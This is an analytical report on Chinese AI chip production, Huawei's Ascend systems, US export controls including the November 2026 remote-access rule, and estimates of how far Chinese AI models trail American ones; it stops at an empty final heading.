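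Adding chips helps only if data can move between them quickly. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full SuperPod. Each chip can send about one terabyte a second into the network, slightly more than in Nvidia's Blackwell rack. But data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

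A SuperPod's performance therefore depends on keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Mixture-of-experts models suit it fairly well. They have many specialised parts but use only a few for each piece of text, so operators can spread the parts over many chips that exchange small messages. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but notes that the company hasn't published the network measurements needed for a proper comparison with Nvidia.

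Huawei's systems use a lot of energy, partly because of the extra chips and the optical links that carry data between racks. To reduce the links' power use, Huawei has designed the Ascend 960 supernode with near-packaged optics, which place the optical components close to the chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) and Mint.

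Larger systems also fail more often, because they have more parts that can break. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator, together with its share of the network, fails once in ten years on average. A 72-chip rack would then have a failure about every 51 days, and an 8,192-chip SuperPod about every 11 hours. The ratio between the two would be the same for any failure rate. Nvidia had difficulty manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell rack.

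Customers are buying more of the smaller systems. Huawei had deployed just over 300 of them by September 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), and more than 1,000 a year later. If each has 384 accelerators, 1,000 systems contain about 384,000. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the larger Ascend 950 system has also entered large-scale commercial use. The size of these installations is unclear. The system Huawei showed publicly in July had 1,024 accelerators, an eighth of the maximum, according to Tom's Hardware.

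### Making the software work

Software determines how much of a chip's peak speed a developer can use. SemiAnalysis tested two inference programs on the same Nvidia system, and one produced nearly five times as much text per second as the other. Epoch AI judges that CANN, Huawei's rival to Nvidia's CUDA, is years behind. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C delivered about 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, although it has about 80 per cent of the H100's theoretical processing power. Software probably accounts for part of the difference.

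Huawei is trying to make the switch from CUDA easier for programmers. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the 950 has circuits that support CUDA's style of programming. Huawei has also released much of CANN as open source and is making its chips work with PyTorch.

More use should also lead to better software. Nvidia improved CUDA for years by fixing problems that leading AI developers ran into, and Huawei could now do the same with Chinese developers. These developers have a strong incentive to get the most out of scarce chips, and they may be more willing than closed American companies to tell a supplier how their models work. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun, because Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

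China has several incompatible platforms, which slows the process down. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found that moving a model between Chinese platforms is costly, according to Global Times. A developer's fix for Huawei's chips may be of little use on Cambricon's.

### How much computing power China produces

Huawei's Ascend chips are much less powerful than Nvidia's current chips, so Epoch AI compares the two companies' output by converting it into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 come to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to about 23 million. Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

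Other published figures need more care. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2 per cent in 2027. The paper takes these figures from another source and doesn't explain the assumptions behind them. They match a Council on Foreign Relations scenario, which gives rounded shares of 5 per cent for 2025, 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027.

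The Council on Foreign Relations called the assumptions in that scenario "very aggressive". Under those assumptions, Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. In the council's median scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its share starts below 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent by 2027.

The aggressive assumption for 2025 now looks about right, as Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between the two scenarios. The 2.2 per cent figure for 2027 is less certain. Huawei would have to find memory for four million chips just after its stockpile of foreign memory runs out, although the scenario doesn't account for the faster 960 chips that Huawei now plans to release that year.

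China's self-reliance depends more on what it could make without foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This estimate excludes chips like the 950PR, which don't use HBM. If CXMT supplies the memory for all 750,000 of them, Huawei could make about 990,000 chips with Chinese memory in 2026. Each 950 is equivalent to roughly half an H100, so these chips would amount to about 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Most of that would come from chips poorly suited to training.

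Epoch AI estimates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030 if Chinese memory production grows very rapidly. That would be a huge increase, but only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

Adding China's other chipmakers doesn't change the comparison much. Epoch AI attributes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing production to Huawei, which implies that all Chinese makers together will produce a little under 5 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all expanding, but they need HBM from the same Chinese suppliers as Huawei, so some of their growth will use memory that Huawei would otherwise have used. Other American companies also produce a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Google's AI chips in 2025 had, in total, about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's.

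### Rising prices and market share

The shortage is already raising chip prices in China. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent in 2026 and told customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 of the chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

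Morgan Stanley nevertheless forecasts that domestic companies will have 86 per cent of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, Mint reports. As with the UBS forecast, a rising share doesn't guarantee an adequate supply, because a higher price for Huawei's chips increases the company's share of spending without adding computing power.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, argues that less advanced chips are worth accepting for a secure supply. He complained that foreign suppliers agree to sell chips one day and refuse the next, and said that with Huawei's chips "at least we have something". Self-reliance in this sense is a fallback, and its value depends heavily on what customers can do with the chips.

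### Why training is harder to move than inference

Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips than training because operators can run copies of a finished model on separate groups of chips, each serving different users. If one group fails, its users have to wait or move to another, but the rest of the service continues. Operators can also use Chinese chips for some requests and Nvidia chips for others while engineers improve the software.

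Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months. In each step, the chips process different examples, work out how to adjust the model's parameters and combine their results before the next step begins, so one slow chip or congested link can delay all the others. The chips also have to store much more than the parameters, including the adjustments and a record of earlier ones. Training therefore depends heavily on processing speed, memory, software and the links between chips, which are the weak points of Chinese hardware.

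DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia will use Huawei chips to run models. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still largely train on Nvidia chips, then use more domestic chips to run the finished models.

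Some claims about training models on domestic chips actually concern inference, which means running a finished model for users. Global Times writes that Chinese companies increasingly train models on domestic chips and gives the example of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says ran on 100,000 domestic chips during a trial and processed 62 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models work with). The trial is impressive evidence of large-scale inference, but it doesn't establish which chips Zhipu used for training.

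The developer iFlytek has a better claim to have trained a model on Chinese chips. In October 2026 it released Spark-X2.6, an open model that Global Times describes as based on "fully domestic computing power". The phrase suggests, but doesn't state, that training as well as inference was domestic. An industry analyst, Ma Jihua, also told the newspaper that some Chinese clusters have established procedures for both pretraining and post-training. It is therefore plausible that developers already train some models entirely on Chinese chips. The same may not be true of frontier models. Huawei expects developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027, which suggests that little frontier training has started on its newest hardware.

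### How long a large training run would take

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what the Inner Mongolia data centre could do if DeepSeek used it for training:

**Days to train = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation) ÷ 86,400**

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 103 days on 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. This assumes that 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed goes into useful work, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, so together they would carry out 5.6 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second.

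On paper, such a cluster would have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s and could train a very large model in a little over three months. The computing power used for frontier training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that pace, the same cluster would need about 434 days for a comparable run one year later.

The result is sensitive to number format and utilisation. If DeepSeek had to do all the calculations in 16 bits and this halved the speed, as it does on an H100, the run would take about 207 days. If utilisation were only 20 per cent, the run would take about 181 days, even in FP8.

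Network delays could easily push utilisation down that far. The chips would fill nearly 20 maximum-size SuperPods, or about 156 of the size Huawei showed in July. At the end of each training step, these systems would have to exchange results over slower links than the ones inside them.

Huawei lists the 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory, but Epoch AI assumes that the chips shipping in 2026 have only 96. With less memory on each chip, developers would have to spread a model over more chips, which would increase the data traffic between them.

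The formula also assumes that nothing breaks. If each chip failed once every ten years on average, a cluster this large would have a failure about every 33 minutes. Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving the model's state and restarting from the last save. If failures and restarts took up a tenth of the time, the run would last about 115 days.

Serving users could delay the training run much more. DeepSeek plans to use the data centre to operate its models, which will occupy many of the chips. If half of them were unavailable for training, the run would take about 207 days, and DeepSeek would have to decide whether a new model was worth taking that much capacity away from its existing users.

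## How Chinese companies get foreign chips

Huawei's chips can't yet replace Nvidia's for training, so Chinese developers still seek foreign chips. They buy them under American licences or through subsidiaries in other countries, rent time on them in overseas data centres, or obtain smuggled ones. American rules now cover all four routes, but for years they only partly restricted two of them.

### How an American export control works

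The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the export rules for chips. The rules start with a performance threshold, based mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the Nvidia H200 a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The score is the same for 8-bit numbers because the chip can process twice as many of them each second.

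A company needs a licence to send a chip above the threshold to a restricted country, and BIS decides on the application under a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, it considers each application on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

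Factories in Asia make most AI accelerators, so the United States controls them through foreign direct product rules. These rules apply to goods made abroad, even with no American parts, if they are the direct product of American software, technology or essential factory equipment, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. A controlled chip also stays under American rules after a foreign company builds it into a server.

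BIS introduced the main controls on AI chips in October 2022. A year later it dropped its limit on the speed of a chip's links to other chips and added one on performance density, the computing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says the 2023 changes also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through them. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within the new limits. The Trump administration still imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant the licences.

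### Licensed sales of the H200

On 15 January 2026 BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Baker McKenzie, 2026). AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 is over the limit at 36,000.

The seller must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also caps shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

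The US government also collects a 25 per cent import duty on chips made in Taiwan, which implements President Trump's condition that it receive a quarter of the revenue. The chips have to enter the United States on their way to China because case-by-case review applies only to exports from the US.

Few of these chips have reached mainland China. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they try to develop their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

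A lack of orders can't be the whole explanation, since Beijing was still keeping large numbers of H200s waiting in Hong Kong that month.

### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia to buy chips for a data centre there. American rules have required a licence for such sales since 17 November 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*. The requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

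In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January and which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, this left it unclear for about a year whether Chinese subsidiaries still needed licences. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied.

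A single anonymous industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad during the period of uncertainty. If the companies received even 200,000 chips, and all were Nvidia B200s, they would have gained the computing power of about 455,000 H100s. That is about half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

The guidance restricts future sales, but data centre operators who otherwise follow the rules can keep using and servicing chips they have already installed "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. In June BIS confirmed that the guidance also covers servers containing the chips, so a subsidiary can't avoid it by buying complete machines.

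### Renting in third countries

A Chinese company that rents computing power doesn't have to buy or import a chip. It sends its data and programs to a foreign data centre over the network and gets the results back. BIS had long advised that export rules didn't apply to this service because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

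As BIS tightened its controls on exports to China, chip imports rose sharply in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the world's ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, the National Law Review reports, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. Import rankings don't measure how much of that capacity Chinese companies used. The best available figure is still the Institute for Progress estimate of 24 per cent of China's AI computing power.

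BIS gave chip sellers a list of warning signs, which included a cloud provider that could not confirm that its users had their headquarters outside China. But a seller could investigate a warning sign and still make the sale, so the list was much weaker than a limit on renting chips.

### Smuggling

The Institute for Progress attributes another 22 per cent of China's AI computing power to smuggled Nvidia chips. Any such estimate is uncertain because smugglers don't report their sales. Usually, a company in a country with easier access to the chips buys them, and someone then diverts them to China. American prosecutors have alleged that a Thai company helped route Nvidia chips to Alibaba.

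US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules, Outlook India reports. Renting can make smuggling harder to detect, because a company with many Chinese customers has an ordinary reason to buy large numbers of chips.

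American agencies disagreed about what to do about Megaspeed. Bessent said the Treasury and three other agencies had wanted for months to put the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. The department had not listed Megaspeed when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued new rules on remote access in November.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

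BIS posted the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, likewise wrote that the rule would apply once published there, but the Associated Press story on ABC News said it applied immediately.

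**The size threshold.** Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. VOA put the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The number depends on the chip, as the National Law Review calculated:

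| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This limit leaves a developer of frontier models room for experiments and small services, but not for large pretraining runs. On the same assumptions as before, 758 H100s would need about 30 years for the training run that 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs could finish in 103 days. The limit is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a licence.

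BIS applies the limit to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which share computing resources or workloads over a physical or digital connection. Dividing the work between such sites therefore doesn't get around the limit.

**Duties on suppliers and data centres.** A chip supplier has to find out who will use the chips it sells to a data centre. It must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

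The rule also requires operators to get permission before they start using chips already in a data centre to provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold. BIS applies a rule about goods to this rental service by treating the change of use as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves the hardware (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

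A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by having a foreign customer rent the chips and train a model on its behalf. Holland & Knight says a licence may be necessary if the supplier has reason to know of such an arrangement.

Data centres that supplied this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Shipments on their way when BIS published the rule could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS will review licence applications case by case, so some large rental contracts could continue.

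Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Holland & Knight also describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved companies, but the other legal summaries mention only the five countries.

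**Exemptions.** Chip recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the licence for the five countries if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. They must still follow the rule on renting to Chinese customers. That rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a user, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, so a company couldn't use this exemption to train a chatbot.

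The text also omits data centres inside the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover renting their computing power. A Chinese company could in principle still rent American chips there, though it would depend on a supplier fully under US jurisdiction.

**Chips designed in China and made abroad.** The rule tightens checks on foreign factories that manufacture or package advanced chips. It gives them fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer in China or certain other countries is not a controlled data centre chip. In most cases, they can do so only if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Huawei used a shell company to get wafers from TSMC in 2024, which gives BIS reason to worry about this route.

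### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

BIS says large-scale renting was already illegal in some cases. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this phrase always covered a data centre where a Chinese remote user used more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

That seems inconsistent with the bureau's earlier advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote use of controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the November rule.

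BIS normally writes its own rules, but it described this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the timing to the controversy over Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Because the rule came out of a dispute between departments, it could change if their relative influence shifts.

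### Beijing's response

China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of interfering in China's trade and technology cooperation with other countries. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 17 November that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and violating understandings between the two governments, according to VOA. He warned that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests, but did not say whether or how it would retaliate.

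Beijing has less control over rented computing power than over imports. It can keep H200s in Hong Kong or let them into the mainland, but it can't make a Malaysian data centre continue to serve Chinese customers. The operator depends on Washington for new chips.

### Owned and rented chips

Chips already in mainland China are the most secure part of the foreign supply. If Washington stops all further sales, companies there can still use the H200s and smuggled chips they have for training or inference. Repairs may become harder, and the chips will become less competitive as newer ones appear.

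A chip that a Chinese subsidiary owns in another country is less secure, because BIS has promised only that operators can keep using it until further notice. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. According to Stan, the department could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List.

Rented computing power is the easiest kind of foreign supply to cut off because the customer owns only its data and programs. The United States can do so without seizing any chips, since a data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence risks losing access to future American hardware. Its operator may decide that a Chinese contract isn't worth the risk. Even a data centre that hopes for a licence may be reluctant to promise capacity for a long training run before BIS has decided.

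The November rule probably won't cut off all the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, because some customers will stay below the threshold and others may use data centres that obtain licences. Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", but existing providers still had almost three months to apply.

The overseas chips can also be better than those China is allowed to buy. According to Bessent, the H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese customers can buy with a licence. Nvidia's B200, which foreign data centres can use, has more than twice the H200's TPP. A developer that lost 10,000 rented B200s would need nearly 23,000 H200s to replace their computing power, more than the total of about 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August.

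## How far Chinese models are behind

Despite their shortage of good chips, Chinese developers have usually stayed within a year of the American frontier. Estimates of the gap in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months, because people used different tests, models and dates.

### Turning scores into months

The capability gap, measured in months, is the time between an American model reaching a level and a Chinese model matching it. A single test tracks this gap poorly over several years because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

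To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how this works, using scores from Epoch AI's 2026 data:

1. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6.
2. OpenAI had released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, on 7 August 2025. Kimi K2.6 is slightly better.
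3. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It scores 153.5, which is more than one point above Kimi K2.6.
4. The American frontier therefore passed Kimi's level on 18 November, 153 days earlier, so the gap was five months.

The lag would be 256 days, or more than eight months, if counted from the release of GPT-5 instead. American developers probably reached 151.6 between the two releases, but nobody outside the companies can tell when.

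Another way to estimate the lag is to divide the difference in scores by the speed of progress. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 6.1 points is again about five months of progress.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Measured in months, it shrinks suddenly when a Chinese developer releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next such release. Measured in points, it also widens suddenly when an American developer releases a better model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, and the American lead grew from 6.1 to 7.8 points.

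Small revisions to models' scores can change the measured gap as much as new models do. In its data to December 2025, Epoch AI put DeepSeek-V3.2 about two points below OpenAI's o3. In the 2026 data the difference is only 0.8 points, so the two models count as level under the one-point rule.

### The main estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) scores them with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI then finds the American model closest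 in ability to each Chinese model and checks when it came out.

Other estimates are less formal. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society cites "recent market data" but doesn't explain how he converted it into a number of months. Two more estimates followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, one in Nathan Lambert's AI newsletter, Interconnects, and the other from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. Fedasiuk's report "China has caught up in frontier AI" features in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

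| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on its index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on its index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Unspecified market data | 2 to 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, in five fields | About 8 months |
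| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) | July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, on cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| Interconnects | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with leading American models | 3 to 5 months |
| Fedasiuk, in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | After Kimi K3's release | Kimi K3 with leading American models | A couple of weeks |
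| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Publicly released models | 6 to 7 months |

ChinaTalk's estimate is the most recent, but it relies mainly on Epoch AI's average gap since 2023, which is weak evidence about the gap in December 2026. The estimates based on Kimi K3 reflect only the period just after a major Chinese release, when the gap was at its smallest.

Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from a lenient test, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the data leave at least a 5 per cent chance that it is better than the older closed model. The stricter test requires a higher score and gives a lag of six months. Closed models led by eight points on average, which would be nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

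### Why the estimates differ

**The percentage gap between two models' scores does not show how many months apart they are.** On Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points in the week of 16–22 November 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1,488, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The difference is 2.6 per cent of the leader's score, but this percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. Kimi K3 also ranked below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released more than nine months earlier.

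**Developers can train for public tests.** V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Its two main software tests show how much the choice matters. SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, measures how well models fix reported problems in existing programs, while PortBench, which is not public, measures how well they rewrite a program in another programming language.

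| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

Claude Opus 4.6 also did much worse on PortBench, so training for the public test can't explain all of the difference. PortBench may separate strong models better. But Epoch AI has found other evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks their developers may work harder to raise public scores.

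Kimi K3 is an exception. On a private test of office work with thousands of input files, it scored 1,543, just behind Claude Fable 5's 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). But it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

**Public comparisons leave out unreleased models.** American developers often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. The size of the adjustment is a personal estimate, but increasing the lead seems right.

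**Chinese models are much further behind on long, multi-step tasks than on short questions.** In one of CAISI's maths tests, GLM-5.2 solved 98 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 99 per cent. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a longer task, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

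The chance of a mistake grows with each step of a task. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* calculates that a model with a 15 per cent chance of error at each of 20 steps has less than a 4 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake, compared with 36 per cent if the error rate is 5 per cent. A modest difference in reliability can therefore determine whether a model completes a long task, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

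Tools can narrow the gap on difficult questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. With search and the ability to run code, DeepSeek scored 63.9 and Claude scored 63.6. The developers appear to have reported these figures themselves. Tencent admits that its new Hy4 model still trails in research-level maths and long coding tasks.

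### The latest Chinese models

Chinese developers released several major models in the autumn of 2026, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. In November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which can interpret images and has broader programming capabilities than its predecessor, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).

Alibaba made the boldest claim, saying that Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding tests and beat both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* (2026). The claim is harder to check because Qwen4-Max, unlike most leading Chinese models, is not open-weight.

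Arena's user rankings supported part of Alibaba's claim. Qwen4-Max ranked ninth for building web pages and other front-end software, with 1,751 points. It was level with OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra, within the margin of error, but clearly behind Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Its lag on this one skill was therefore about two months. However, Arena measures what users like, and they may like an attractive web page even if its code is faulty.

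Chinese models did less well on broader tests. In November, the SuperCLUE benchmark tested 19 models on programming, maths, long documents, following instructions and avoiding false statements. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 71.8, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.5, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 59.0 and GLM-5.3 with 50.7. SuperCLUE is Chinese, so a bias towards American models is unlikely to explain the gap.

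Kimi K3.1 Pro was also 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Its score of 47 can't be compared with Kimi K3's 57 in July because the index changed in between.

### Whether the gap has grown or shrunk

The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026 and appears to have widened again in the autumn. In December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI then estimated the gap at about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and six for GLM-5.2 in June.

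Kimi K3 brought Chinese developers closer still. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. Moonshot's own, more favorable results showed Kimi K3 beating GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model, on 19 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

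American developers then released a series of stronger models, and Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, didn't keep up. In November it ranked below the older Kimi K3 on Arena's overall list, although the difference was within the margin of error.

The gap shows no clear trend over the whole year. Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The timing of a few releases could easily explain such a small increase. American developers have much more computing power, and the gap isn't larger partly because Chinese developers learn from American models.

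### What a lag means in use

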